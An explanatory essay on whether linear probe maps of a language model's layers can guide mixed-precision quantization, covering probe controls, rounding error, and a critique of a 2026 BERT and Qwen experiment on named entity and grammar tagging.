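# Linear probes as a guide to model compression

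## What probes measure and what compression does

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property, such as a word's part of speech, from the internal state of a neural network. Compression shrinks a trained network so that it takes less memory or runs faster, usually with some loss of accuracy. Whoever compresses a network must choose which parts to shrink most. Probes take little compute to train and give a separate result for each layer, so they are a natural candidate for guiding that choice.

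Suppose a company needs a language model only to mark the names of people, places and organisations in text, a task called named entity recognition. The model has twelve layers and stores each of its weights, the numbers it learned in training, in 16 bits. The company would like to store most of them in 2 bits. An engineer trains a probe for names at every layer and finds that accuracy rises through the first half of the network and then levels off. Whether this means the second half adds nothing to the task and can be stored in 2 bits depends on what the probe measured and what rounding does to a layer. It also matters that a probe can detect a property at a layer where the model doesn't use it.

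### Layers and the residual stream

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In BERT-base, the small version of a Google model studied in much of the early probing work, the list has 768 entries. Each layer takes in the vectors for all the tokens and updates them. A token's vector after a given layer is its hidden state. BERT-base has twelve layers, so each token has thirteen hidden states, counting the vector that enters the first layer.

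BERT and nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each layer adds its output to its input. If h(k) is the hidden state after layer k, then roughly h(k) = h(k−1) + r(h(k−1)), where r is the layer's computation. Part of r is attention, which moves information between tokens, and the rest processes each token separately. The running sum is called the residual stream. BERT also rescales the sum after each addition. What an early layer adds to the stream stays there until a later layer overwrites it, so a probe at layer 9 may detect information that layer 3 added.

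In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) compared the residual stream with the attention outputs that feed it, in BERT and several newer models. In the middle layers, probes identified a word's base form (*walk* for *walked*) with an accuracy of roughly 0.2 to 0.4 from attention outputs and 0.6 to 0.9 from the residual stream.

### Training a probe, and checking it

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the method on image classifiers. They ran a network over labelled examples, took the features at layer k, and fitted a classifier of the form softmax(Wh + b), which multiplies the features h by a matrix W, adds a vector b and turns the result into a probability for each label. Training changes only W and b, and the network stays frozen. The fitting problem is convex, meaning that every local optimum is a global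 one, so a low score reflects the features more than chance variation in training. The experimenter then scores the probe on unseen examples and repeats the process at the next layer. Many later studies replace the softmax with ridge regression, which finds W in one step as (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY, with the hidden states in the rows of X, the labels in Y, and λ a penalty on large weights. A plot of accuracy against layer is called a probe map, and the layer with the highest accuracy is the probe peak.

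On ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, the probes' error rate was 99% on the raw input, 94% after the first residual block, 51% after the thirteenth and 31% after the sixteenth and last. The later blocks cannot have added information about the photograph, because each one computes only from the previous one's output. Alain and Bengio rightly concluded that a probe measures how accessible information is to a linear classifier, and that deeper layers had put the same information into a more convenient form. So when probe accuracy falls, the information may be gone, or it may be in a form that a linear classifier cannot use.

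A high probe score alone proves little about what a network has learned. Alain and Bengio found that probe error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers of a small digit-recognition network even when its weights were random and untrained, so much of the accuracy came from training the probe.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe's accuracy depends on its own ability to memorise. They assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random and used that tag for every occurrence of the word. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. On the first layer of ELMo, a language model from just before BERT, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on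 random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The main argument for keeping probes linear is that the larger probe was barely more accurate on the real tags but much better at memorising random ones.

The control can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). Hewitt and Liang attribute this to word identity being easier to extract from the first layer, since a probe can often predict the tag from the word alone. An engineer who protected the highest-scoring layer would therefore choose a different one depending on whether they measured accuracy or selectivity.

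The weakness of control tasks is that they assume the hidden states hold nothing about the random labels, so that any success belongs to the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption because a probing method that seemed highly selective on other tests still got 74.5% of random tags right. Hidden states contain word identity, which is all that the control task requires. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the hidden states, which makes the result less dependent on how the experimenter tunes the probe. Hewitt and Liang's subtraction is still in ordinary use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), a review of interpretability research, gives it as the check on probe accuracy.

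### Grammar first, names later?

*BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) is the best-known map of what probes find at different layers of a model. Older language software tagged parts of speech, then parsed the sentence, then found names, then worked out who did what to whom, and finally decided which phrases refer to the same thing. Tenney and colleagues trained probes on BERT for eight such tasks and reported that the information appears across BERT's layers in about that order.

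Both of their measures combined information from several layers, though people often cite them as single-layer probe peaks. For the first, they gave a probe all the layers at once, and it learned how much weight to give each. For the second, they gave a probe layers 0 to k and recorded the gain Δ(k) in its score from adding layer k. The average of k weighted by those gains, Σ k·Δ(k) / Σ Δ(k), is the "expected layer" for the task. The probes were also somewhat more expressive than linear ones.

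Names fit this pattern less neatly than grammar does. Layer 1 was enough to resolve many of them, but a long tail of harder cases needed later layers. One test sentence began "he smoked toronto in the playoffs". Probes on the lower layers labelled Toronto as a city. At higher layers, once the probes for sentence structure showed that Toronto was the object of "smoked", the label changed to an organisation, the sports team. For the company with the name tagger, this spread matters more than the average, since easy names may be readable in the earliest layers while the ambiguous ones, which are presumably why it wants a language model, need the deeper layers. Tenney and colleagues warned that observing a pattern with a probe does not show how the model uses it.

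Later work casts doubt on the simple ordering of tasks by layer. In *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021) pointed out that some test examples span more text than others, and that BERT tends to need more layers for the longer ones. When they grouped examples by length, grammatical dependencies had a lower expected layer than names in every group. But dependencies spanning nine or more tokens had a higher expected layer than names spanning three to five. By varying the mix of lengths across seven tasks, they could produce 196 different rankings of the tasks from the same model.

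There is still evidence of some ordering across layers. *Where meaning lives* (Tikhomirova and Wulff, 2026) probed ten models of up to 32 billion parameters for 58 properties of words, and found that properties like frequency were generally easiest to read in earlier layers than those where properties like emotional tone were easiest to read. *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (Liu, Srinivasan and Penn, 2026) describes the pipeline idea as heavily contested but offers evidence for it that doesn't involve probes. In the early layers of five models, from BERT to Llama 3.2, vectors that point the same way as a function word such as "the" tend to be short. The correlation between being a function word and having this effect reached 0.8 in early layers and declined with depth, which suggests that the models sort words by grammatical role early on.

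A sharp peak would be more useful to an engineer than an ordering, but the peaks are often not sharp. When Tikhomirova and Wulff fed words in with surrounding text, selectivity stayed at 80 to 90% of its maximum through large parts of the network. Li and Subramani found inflection (past tense, plural and so on) readable at 90 to 100% accuracy at practically every layer of their English models. Results this flat give no reason to prefer one layer over another. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) argues that a claim about what is linearly readable has a definite meaning only for a stated model, layer, property and dataset. That seems a sensible way to read all of these results, including Tenney's.

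### Rounding weights

Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits by rounding it to one of a small set of levels. With b bits there are 2^b levels. Evenly spaced levels are the simplest choice and, according to *Mixed-Precision Quantization for Language Models* (2025), the most widely adopted one. Min-max rounding places the lowest level at the smallest weight and the highest at the largest. Since 2^b levels have 2^b − 1 gaps between them, the step from one level to the next is

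step = (max − min) / (2^b − 1).

The computer stores the number of the nearest level and converts it back into a weight when it needs one. The error is at most half a step either way. If it is equally likely to fall anywhere in that interval, an assumption that *Q-ARVD* (2026) and much other work on quantization make, its variance is step²/12. For weights between −1 and 1 this gives:

| Bits | Levels | Step | Error variance | A weight of 0.10 becomes |
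| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 256 | 0.008 | 0.000005 | 0.098 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.065 | 0.00035 | 0.097 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.037 | 0.33 |

Going from 8 bits to 2 makes the step 85 times wider and the error variance about 7,200 times larger. The formula probably understates the error at 2 bits, because trained weights mostly cluster around zero and none of the four levels (−1, −0.33, 0.33 and 1) is at zero. A weight very close to zero is off by about a third, so its squared error is 0.11, three times the formula's value.

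One extreme weight increases the overall rounding error, because the range sets the step size. Adding a weight of 9 to the example increases the range from 2 to 10, which makes every step five times wider and the error variance 25 times larger. At 2 bits the levels become −1, 2.33, 5.67 and 9, so every ordinary weight below 0.67 rounds to −1.

Real weights have the same problem to a lesser degree. *ICQuant* (Li, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) measured the weights of Llama2-7B and found that the most extreme 5% take up about half of the range. Halving the range would allow the same precision with one bit fewer per weight, so in effect one bit of every weight is used to cover that 5%. The loss is small when each weight has 8 bits but severe when it has only 2.

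The usual remedy is to round each column of a weight matrix separately, using its own minimum and maximum, instead of sharing one range across the whole matrix. The weight of 9 then coarsens the steps in only one column, and the other 767 in a BERT-sized matrix keep their fine steps. (Whether the slices are columns or rows depends on how the software lays out the matrix.) Engineers can also divide the matrix into smaller groups of, say, 128 weights, but this requires storing more scales. *SchurQuant* (2026) puts the extra storage at about 0.125 bits per weight, which is one 16-bit scale shared among 128 weights. Smaller groups help only up to a point, because many can still contain extreme weights. Li, Hanna and colleagues found extreme weights scattered almost evenly along most rows, and if 5% of weights are extreme and fall at random, only about one in 700 groups of 128 will contain none.

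All of this concerns weights. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (Jokar, 2026), a survey of the field, explains that rounding the hidden states as well is harder because their outliers are worse. It also reports that most competitive 4-bit research methods now transform the numbers before rounding, often with a rotation that spreads an outlier's size over many coordinates. Plain min-max rounding is far from the state of the art, so its failure at low bit widths in an experiment does not necessarily mean that better methods would fail there too.

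### Spending a bit budget

Quantization keeps every weight but stores it with fewer bits. Pruning removes weights, either individually, by setting them to zero, or in groups such as attention heads. Layer removal deletes whole layers and connects the remaining ones directly. The remaining layers fit together without rewiring because the residual stream vector has the same length when it enters and leaves each layer.

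Mixed precision is quantization that gives some layers or weights more bits than others. A fair comparison with using the same precision for every weight keeps the average number of bits per weight equal. For example, a model with twelve layers of equal size averages 5 bits per weight if six layers use 8 bits and six use 2, and 4 bits per weight if four layers use 8 bits and eight use 2.

The table shows that, with the same range of weights in every layer, the half-and-half plan has an average error variance about 53 times that of uniform 5-bit rounding, because error variance rises far more in the 2-bit layers than it falls in the 8-bit ones. If harm to the output grew in proportion to error variance, the plan would do less harm than uniform rounding only if the same rounding error did over a hundred times more harm in the 8-bit layers than in the 2-bit ones. Harm may not grow in proportion,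 and a tagger may tolerate a good deal of error before it changes any labels. Still, a mixed plan this extreme needs layers that differ greatly in their sensitivity to error, and some way to identify the sensitive ones.

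## Four facts about a layer that are easily confused

A probe map for names doesn't directly show which layers the company can round to 2 bits. Getting from the map to that decision requires four separate claims about a layer, and each needs its own measurement. The table lists them for names and layer 7.

| Claim | Meaning | Measurement | Depends on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Names are decodable at layer 7 | A probe predicts names from the layer's hidden states well above suitable controls | Probe accuracy on unseen text, compared with a control | The type of probe, the labels, the data and the control |
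| Layer 7 builds names | The layer's own computation makes names decodable, or easier to decode | A probe with the states before and after the layer beats a probe with only the states before it | All of the above, and which token the probe reads |
| The model uses names at layer 7 | Changing that information there, and nothing else, changes the output | An intervention on the hidden states, compared with a random change of similar size | The task, the output measure and the intervention |
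| Layer 7 tolerates compression | Compressing this layer alone by a stated amount costs little on a stated measure | The whole model's score after rounding only this layer's weights | The number of bits, the rounding method and the measure |

The first three claims concern one property at one layer, while the fourth concerns the weights that the layer uses for all its computation on every token. A layer can therefore be fragile for reasons unrelated to names.

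### Information can be present but hard to read

In ResNet-50, probe accuracy rose with depth although no block could add information about the photograph. The same limit applies to every network. The mutual information I(A; B) is the number of bits by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. If a layer computes its output H(k+1) from H(k) and nothing else, then for any property Y of the input

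I(Y; H(k+1)) ≤ I(Y; H(k)).

This is the data-processing inequality.

A layer can make a property easier to read while destroying information. Suppose one number x in the hidden state is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, and the property is whether x is more than 0.5 away from zero. A linear classifier can cut the line at only one point, so its best accuracy is 75%. A cut at 0.5, for example, misclassifies every x below −0.5. If the next layer replaces x with |x|, the same kind of classifier scores 100%, but the sign of x is lost.

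*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of decryption. An encrypted document has as much mutual information with its topic as the plain text does, but a text classifier gets almost nothing from it. The paper therefore defines information relative to a family V of classifiers, such as all linear ones. Let H_V(Y | R) be the lowest average of −log p that any classifier in V can reach, where p is the probability it gives the correct label after seeing R. Let H_V(Y) be the lowest average without R. Then

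I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R).

If V contains every possible function, V-information is ordinary mutual information, which cannot grow with depth. If V contains only linear classifiers, V-information can grow with depth, and a linear probe estimates it. Ordinary mutual information would be useless for choosing layers because, according to *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021), BERT's hidden states provably contain exactly the same information about any task as the original sentence.

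A linear probe is still an imperfect stand-in for the rest of the network. *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training* (2020) counts information as usable if later layers can easily extract it, and those layers can compute functions that a linear probe cannot. Lee and colleagues describe a small GPT model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes could tell black stones from white ones with only 62 to 75% accuracy, but accuracy reached 99% when the experimenters labelled the stones "mine" and "yours" instead. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one labelling into the other, so the information was there under either labelling. An engineer with only the first set of labels would have concluded that the model barely tracked the board.

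The inequality applies to the hidden states of all tokens together. A single token's vector can gain information from other tokens through attention. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) studied a vision transformer that counts objects in an image. The transformer treats patches of the image as tokens and adds one extra token, CLS, from which it makes its prediction. CLS starts out the same for every image, but by the middle layers probes could read the count from it with over 90% accuracy. All of that information had to come from the patches. Probes for names also read one token at a time, so a rise in accuracy may mean that information already in the token became easier to read or that attention just brought it in from other tokens.

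Whether a score counts as high depends on the data. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes placing each score between a floor, which is the best score possible from some simple part of the input, and a ceiling, the best possible from the whole input:

share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies into one estimate, and probed for a quantity needed to weight the studies correctly. On a different kind of data, the probe's R², the share of variation it explained, fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the share recovered rose from 78% to 82%. The hidden states captured the quantity as well as before, but the new data contained less information about it. Correcting for the floor and ceiling can't change which layer is the probe peak on a given dataset, since both are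 the same for every layer. The correction matters for comparing scores across datasets or properties.

### The final state, the scores and the answer

A language model converts its last hidden state into a score for each possible answer, then picks the answer with the highest score. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) applies the data-processing inequality to these steps. Its prompts listed several entities with a task for each, followed by distracting text and a question about one entity's task. In one run on Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, a probe identified the right task on 95% of the trials that the model got wrong. This result does not by itself show that the network discarded the right answer before it reached the output.

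Let Z be the correct task, R the final hidden state, S the scores and Ẑ the chosen answer. The model computes S from R and Ẑ from S, so

H(Z | R) ≤ H(Z | S) ≤ H(Z | Ẑ),

where H(Z | R) is the uncertainty about Z that remains for someone who knows R. The information lost between the final state and the scores is H(Z | S) − H(Z | R). Comparing a probe's accuracy with the model's doesn't measure this, because the model's accuracy depends only on Ẑ.

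Ravulapalli and Chadha give a simple counterexample. Suppose the correct answer is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the final state Z equals the correct answer. The model gives answer 0 a score of 0 and answer 1 a score of Z − 2, which is either −2 or −1. It therefore always picks answer 0 and is wrong half the time, while a probe on the final state is right on every one of those errors. But a classifier given both scores is also always right, because a second score of −1 means the answer is 1, so the information about the correct answer is lost only when the model picks the highest score.

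They also trained one classifier on Pythia's final states and another on its scores, and compared the two on the model's errors. At the end of pretraining they found no detectable difference, so there was no sign that the final state held anything the scores lacked. This is weak evidence because the test prompts used new wording and the classifiers were right only 14% and 18% of the time, about the same as guessing among the six tasks in the prompt.

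The same distinction affects how an engineer measures damage from compression. Rounding can shift every score slightly without changing which is highest. It can also change which score is highest when the top two are close, even if a linear probe can still read the hidden states almost as well as before.

### Building a property or carrying it along

Some properties can already be read from the input embedding, the vector that enters the first layer. For example, "walked" and "walk" have different embeddings, so a probe for past tense may score well at layer 9 even though no layer computed the tense.

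Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, separated the two by training one probe on the embedding joined to a layer's hidden state, and another on the embedding joined to a vector of zeros. The difference between the probes' scores measures what the layer adds to the embedding. In RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, part-of-speech information had appeared to fade in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the part already available in the embedding faded, and the rest persisted into deeper layers. For names, accounting for the embedding did not change the pattern across layers, so a map of where names are encoded seems less prone to this mistake.

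To test whether layer 7 builds names, one would replace the embedding in this method with the hidden state after layer 6. Even then, a gain could come from attention copying information that an earlier layer built at another token.

Li and Subramani studied 25 models across six languages, and their results include two properties that start in the embedding. Probes could read inflection at nearly every layer in English and almost as well in the other languages, with Turkish lowest at 80 to 90%. Accuracy for the base form started high and fell with depth, in Turkish from 95% to 25%. Neither curve identifies a layer that builds the property. An engineer who protected the layers with the highest probe accuracy for base forms from compression would be protecting the layers that had just received the word.

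It isn't clear what happens to the base form in later layers. Li and Subramani suggest that it becomes less linear, but at most depths a small non-linear probe did only slightly better than the linear one. Task difficulty may explain part of the contrast, because there are far more base forms than inflections and rare words caused most of the errors.

Selectivity was also close to zero for base forms, against 0.4 to 0.6 for inflection, and Li and Subramani infer that the high early accuracy came mostly from surface correlations. The control is a poor guide here, because finding a base form and memorising the random labels both depend largely on recognising the word form. Selectivity would therefore probably be near zero even if the hidden states held word identity perfectly.

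### Three layers from one curve

Even when a map has a clear shape, there is more than one way to pick a layer from it. Here is an invented map for a twelve-layer model, with a control that scores 50% at every layer:

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy (%) | 52 | 54 | 61 | 63 | 66 | 78 | 85 | 88 | 90 | 91 | 90 | 87 | 84 |

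If "decodable" means at least 10 points above the control, the property first becomes decodable at layer 2. The steepest rise, 12 points, is at layer 5, and the peak is at layer 9. If an engineer keeps every layer up to and including the chosen one at 8 bits and rounds the rest to 2, the model averages 3 bits per weight for layer 2, 4.5 for layer 5 and 6.5 for layer 9.

The steepest rise is the best evidence of which layers build the information, because it shows where the hidden states changed most. First appearance depends on an arbitrary threshold, and moves to layer 4 if the threshold is 15 points. The peak mostly shows where improvement stops, and here a new test set could easily reorder layers 8, 9 and 10. But protecting only the layers up to the steepest rise is risky, because the last six points, gained between layers 6 and 9, might come from the ambiguous names.

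Sometimes probes score equally well at every layer. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used probes on Chameleon-7B, a model trained on both images and text, to distinguish puzzles about following directions from puzzles about true-or-false expressions. The probes scored 100% at all 32 layers because the two kinds of puzzle use different words. Jiang (2026) points out in *Refit the Probe* that when layers tie like this, the "best" layer depends only on how the software breaks ties.

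An intervention did find differences between Chameleon's layers. Zhang and colleagues took the direction v that separates the average text token from the average image token, and removed it from the hidden state h:

h′ = h − (h·v)v.

Doing this at layer 5 alone lowered accuracy on the directions puzzles by 27.6 points and raised accuracy on the true-or-false expressions by 5.6 points. Doing it at layer 20 barely changed accuracy on the directions puzzles.

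However, the probe identified the kind of puzzle, while the intervention removed a difference between text and images. The accuracy of a probe restricted to the direction v varied more across layers, averaging 94% in layers 0 to 6, 98% in layers 7 to 15 and 68% after that. That probe would have narrowed the search to the first half of the network but not to layer 5. Chameleon was also bad at the directions puzzles to begin with. In a related run it scored 41% on them, even though they are yes-or-no questions, so some of the drop may reflect badly formed answers more than lost spatial reasoning.

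### Showing that the model uses a property

Removing a direction can show that the output depends on it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) removed a direction that distinguishes true statements from false ones at layer 20 of a language model. This changed the model's behaviour on 18.1% of statements, compared with only 0.7% when random features were removed. Such a test has to measure the model's own output. Li and Subramani also altered hidden states, for instance to turn past tense into "-ing" forms, but they checked the result with their own probe. Their result therefore shows that the property is easy to change, but not that the model uses it.

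A small effect is harder to interpret, because removing one direction may leave the information in place. Jiang gives the example of a hidden state (y, y), which stores the same value twice. If a probe reads the first copy and the experimenter deletes it, a newly trained probe can read the second. If the model also reads the second copy, its output doesn't change, even though the model depends on y. Information also survived deletion in a small transformer that tracks how deeply brackets are nested. Deleting the probe's direction reduced the model's accuracy by nearly a third, but a retrained probe still scored 100%. The experiment showed that the output depended on that direction, but not what would happen without the information.

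In a stricter test, the experimenter removes one direction, retrains the probe, removes the new direction, and repeats this until no linear probe beats chance. The experimenter then compares the effect on the model with the effect of removing the same number of random directions. This test still covers only information that a linear probe can read.

### Tolerance, and how the claims combine

To measure a layer's sensitivity, an engineer rounds that layer and leaves the others at full precision. The result applies only to that number of bits and that way of rounding, and it depends on what the engineer measures. *You Had One Job* (2025) notes that mixed-precision methods typically rely on general criteria, such as average scores across tasks or how well a compressed layer reproduces its original output. A layer that looks sensitive on those measures may matter little for tagging names.

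The measurement also has to come after the compressed layer. Rounding layer 9 cannot change the hidden states at layer 5, so a probe at layer 5 will show no damage however badly the rounding hurts the final labels. A layer may tolerate rounding only because other layers duplicate what it computes.

The properties decodable, used and tolerant can occur in any combination. In the middle layers of Huang and Chang's counting network, for example, probes decoded the total count poorly from the patches that contained objects. But when Huang and Chang replaced such a patch's hidden state with one from an image with a different count, the prediction switched to that image's count. In the last layers, probes decoded the count from these patches with over 90% accuracy, but replacing the patches' hidden states had no effect.

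Neither this experiment nor the one on true statements involved rounding, so the entries on tolerance below are predictions. The examples about name taggers are invented.

| The property is | A layer that would probably tolerate compression | A layer that probably would not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decodable and used | Truth of a statement at layer 20, with the layer at 8 bits | The same layer at 2 bits |
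| Decodable but not used | Verb tense in a late layer that barely affects a tagger's labels | The count in object patches in the last layer, at 2 bits: the same weights also update CLS, which gives the answer |
| Used but barely decodable | The count in object patches in a middle layer, at 8 bits | The same layer at 2 bits |
| Neither decodable nor used | The author's age in a late layer that barely affects a tagger's labels | The count in CLS in an early layer, at 2 bits: the same weights process the patches that contain the objects |

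## From a probe map to a bit budget: the argument and its 2026 test

*Linear probes tell you where quantization will hurt*, which grew out of coursework at Northeastern University and appeared on the forum LessWrong in July 2026, proposes going straight from a probe map to a compression plan. For the company with the name tagger, the reasoning would run as follows:

1. The layers up to the probe peak build the information about names.
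2. Later layers read that information but don't build it again.
3. So rounding a layer harms names only if the layer is at or before the peak.
4. The task depends on names and on little else.
5. So the company can round every layer after the peak to 2 bits and spend the bits it saves on the layers up to the peak.

The author accepts that a model may not use everything a probe can read, and claims only that what the probe reads and what the model uses coincide in these tests. There is some reason to expect this on a narrow task, because the probe predicts the same label the company wants, so the information it reads is at least enough to do the job. The residual stream also carries forward what layer 5 adds, so that information can reach the end of the network even if the later layers compute nothing useful, as long as their errors don't obscure it.

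The method is also quick, since it needs only one ridge classifier per layer. Trying out plans takes far longer. *Q-BERT* (Shen, Dong and colleagues, 2019), an early study of rounding BERT, counts 3¹², or about 530,000, ways to give each of BERT-base's twelve layers 2, 4 or 8 bits. But rounding each layer alone and measuring the damage takes only twelve runs, so on a small model probes save little time by comparison. They would save more if one map could serve many datasets, which the author set out to show.

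The weak point is the word "read" in the second step. If later layers read the information about names to produce the model's answer, rounding those layers' weights to 2 bits could keep them from reading it correctly, even though the information is intact at layer 5. The fifth step therefore also needs the premise that the later layers can read the information with very coarse weights, or that nobody needs them to read it.

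### The July 2026 experiment

The author worked mainly with BERT-base and CoNLL-2003, a collection of news articles with each word labeled for part of speech, chunk (the phrase it belongs to, such as a noun phrase) and names. The author trained a separate ridge classifier for each property on each of BERT's thirteen hidden states. Accuracy peaked at layer 4 for parts of speech and chunks, and at layer 5 for names.

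Next the author rounded the weights of one layer at a time, using plain min-max rounding with a separate range for each column, then re-ran the probes and recorded how far each property's score fell at the layer where it had peaked. Scores fell when the rounded layer was at or just before that peak. Rounding a later layer changed nothing, so the author concluded that "the later layers really are free to crush".

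The author then used the map to set bit budgets in which each layer gets either 8 bits or 2. With a 5-bit average, six of BERT-base's layers get 8 bits, and with a 4-bit average, four do. The guided plan used the map to choose those layers. The author compared it with a uniform plan that gave every layer the same number of bits, a random choice of layers, and a reversed plan that gave 8 bits to layers the guided plan would cut to 2. The guided plan stayed close to full accuracy down to an average of about 4 bits, while accuracy collapsed under the other three.

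To test whether one map would work on other data, the author applied the CoNLL-2003 map, at an average of 5 bits, to parts of speech in web text, names in tweets (the WNUT dataset) and chunks in the *Wall Street Journal*. The guided plan kept 100%, 99% and 100% of the full-precision score, respectively. Uniform rounding kept 16 to 41%, and the reversed plan kept 2 to 41%. The author had intended this test to give a negative result, since tweets look so unlike newswire from 2003.

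The test does show that the plan still works on different text, but not whether an engineer can work out which property a new task depends on. The author chose the property for each dataset "mostly by common sense", but the probes had already measured all three tasks. A company that wanted to detect sarcasm or rank job applications would have to guess which property mattered.

In BERT-large, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, the peaks were at different layers, but grammar and chunks still peaked before names. A one-layer gap in a single model would have been weak evidence of an order. The author also reports that probes detect edges in earlier layers than depth in vision models. But when the author fine-tuned BERT-base (trained it further) to tag names, the peak for names moved to the last layers, while the other probes behaved as before.

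Qwen2.5-3B, a 36-layer language model that generates text, gave similar results. Chunks peaked at layer 4, parts of speech at layer 8 and names at layer 11. (Chunks and parts of speech had tied in BERT, so only the late position of names carries over.) Rounding any layer after a property's peak again had no effect on that property, and the author counted 25 to 32 of the 36 layers as "free". The guided plan preserved the F1 score down to an average of about 3 bits, while uniform rounding needed 8 bits to match it. F1 combines the share of true labels a tagger finds with the share of its answers that are right.

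The author acknowledges that the evidence is limited to one family of encoders, one generative model, one random seed, tasks that label single tokens, and rounding of weights only. The author expects the method to work on "sharp" tasks like tagging names and probably to fail on general-knowledge questions, which draw on many properties at once.

### A layer can't damage a state computed before it

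The finding that rounding a layer after the peak does no harm is uninformative, because the author measured damage to names at layer 5, and rounding a later layer can't change the hidden states there. If F₁ stands for everything layer 1 does to the hidden states, F₂ for everything layer 2 does, and so on, then

h(5) = F₅(F₄(F₃(F₂(F₁(h(0)))))).

The weights of layers 6 to 12 don't appear in this formula, so the author could have replaced them with random numbers and got the same score to the last digit. This would be true even if the later layers rebuilt the information about names from scratch and the model's answers depended entirely on the rebuilt version. (A model that is writing text would be an exception, because its last layers choose a word that then enters layer 1 as new input. Tagging a fixed text involves no such loop.)

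The "25 to 32 free layers" in Qwen follow from the same fact, since they are just the layers after each peak. Qwen has 36 layers. Chunks peak at layer 4, which leaves 32, and names peak at layer 11, which leaves 25. Any 36-layer network with those peaks would give the same count.

The results for layers before the peak are more interesting because they could have gone differently. Rounding layer 1 changes every later state, so it might have done the worst damage to names. The author reports that the worst damage came from rounding layers at or just before the peak. This supports the first premise, that those layers build the property, though the result comes from only one seed.

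The rest of the test would have been informative if the author had rounded the same layers but always read the score at layer 12, because every layer could then have affected it. If rounding layers 6 to 11 one at a time had not changed that score, that would have been evidence that the later layers merely carry names along and can do so with coarse weights.

### Counting the bits that reach the classifier

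The budget comparison may have the same flaw. BERT-base, as Google released it, fills in missing words and has no output for names or parts of speech, so getting those labels requires training a classifier on one of its hidden states. The author doesn't state which hidden state the budget scores came from, or exactly which layers the guided plan protected.

Suppose the classifier detected names best at layer 5 and the guided plan protected layers 1 to 6, the obvious choice when there is room for six layers. The last column below uses the rounding-error formula and assumes the same range of weights everywhere.

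| Plan | Bits in layers 1–5 | Bits in layer 6 | Bits in layers 7–12 | Average bits | Error variance in layers 1–5, relative to uniform |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guided | 8 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 1/68 |
| Uniform | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Reversed | 2 | 2 | 8 | 5 | 107 |

Every plan averages 5 bits over the whole model, but the classifier uses only the first five layers. The test therefore compares 8, 5 and 2 bits in those layers, and we can predict their order without a probe map. The half-and-half plan has about 53 times the average error variance of uniform rounding over the whole model. If the score comes from layer 5, that penalty disappears, because all the large errors are in later layers.

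The random plan's collapse would also follow. There are 924 ways to choose six layers out of twelve, and only seven include all of layers 1 to 5. About 88% of random plans round at least two of those five layers to 2 bits.

If the classifier read layer 12 instead, the result would be much stronger evidence for the argument. The hidden states would have passed through six layers of 2-bit weights and lost almost nothing that the task needed. It would also be surprising, because 5-bit rounding, which causes far smaller errors, would have had to do its damage in the first half of the network.

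The point at which the guided plan starts to fail is weak evidence that the scores come from the peaks. The plan worked down to an average of about 4 bits, which means four protected layers, and the peaks are at layers 4 and 5. If the scores come from the peaks, we would expect the plan to fail around there, because any smaller budget leaves a 2-bit layer in the classifier's path. But a true map would produce the same breakpoint, since it also implies that the layers up to the peak are the ones that matter.

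The Qwen result is harder to explain by causal order alone. An average of 3 bits over 36 layers allows only six layers at 8 bits, which is enough to reach the peak for chunks at layer 4 but not the peak for names at layer 11. If the F1 score for names held up at 3 bits, then at least five of the eleven layers leading to that peak were at 2 bits and did little harm. That would be a real finding, but it would weaken the argument, which locates the damage in those layers. The author doesn't break the 3-bit result down by property, so it may apply only to chunks.

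If the scores come from the peaks, the budget results show that a classifier does better when the layers beneath it have more bits. If the scores come from the last layer, the results show that half of BERT can tolerate very coarse rounding on three tasks.

### Why did uniform rounding do so badly?

Uniform rounding to 5 bits kept only 16 to 41% of the full-precision score, which is strangely low at every point where it was measured. In a column of 768 weights that follow a bell curve, the smallest and largest weights are about 6.3 standard deviations apart. At 5 bits the step is therefore about 0.2 standard deviations, and the typical error, step/√12, is about 6% of the size of a typical weight. That error is about 0.7% at 8 bits and about 60% at 2 bits. Real columns have more extreme weights than a bell curve, which might double these errors, but a 12% error at 5 bits still seems too small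 to account for losing most of a tagger's score.

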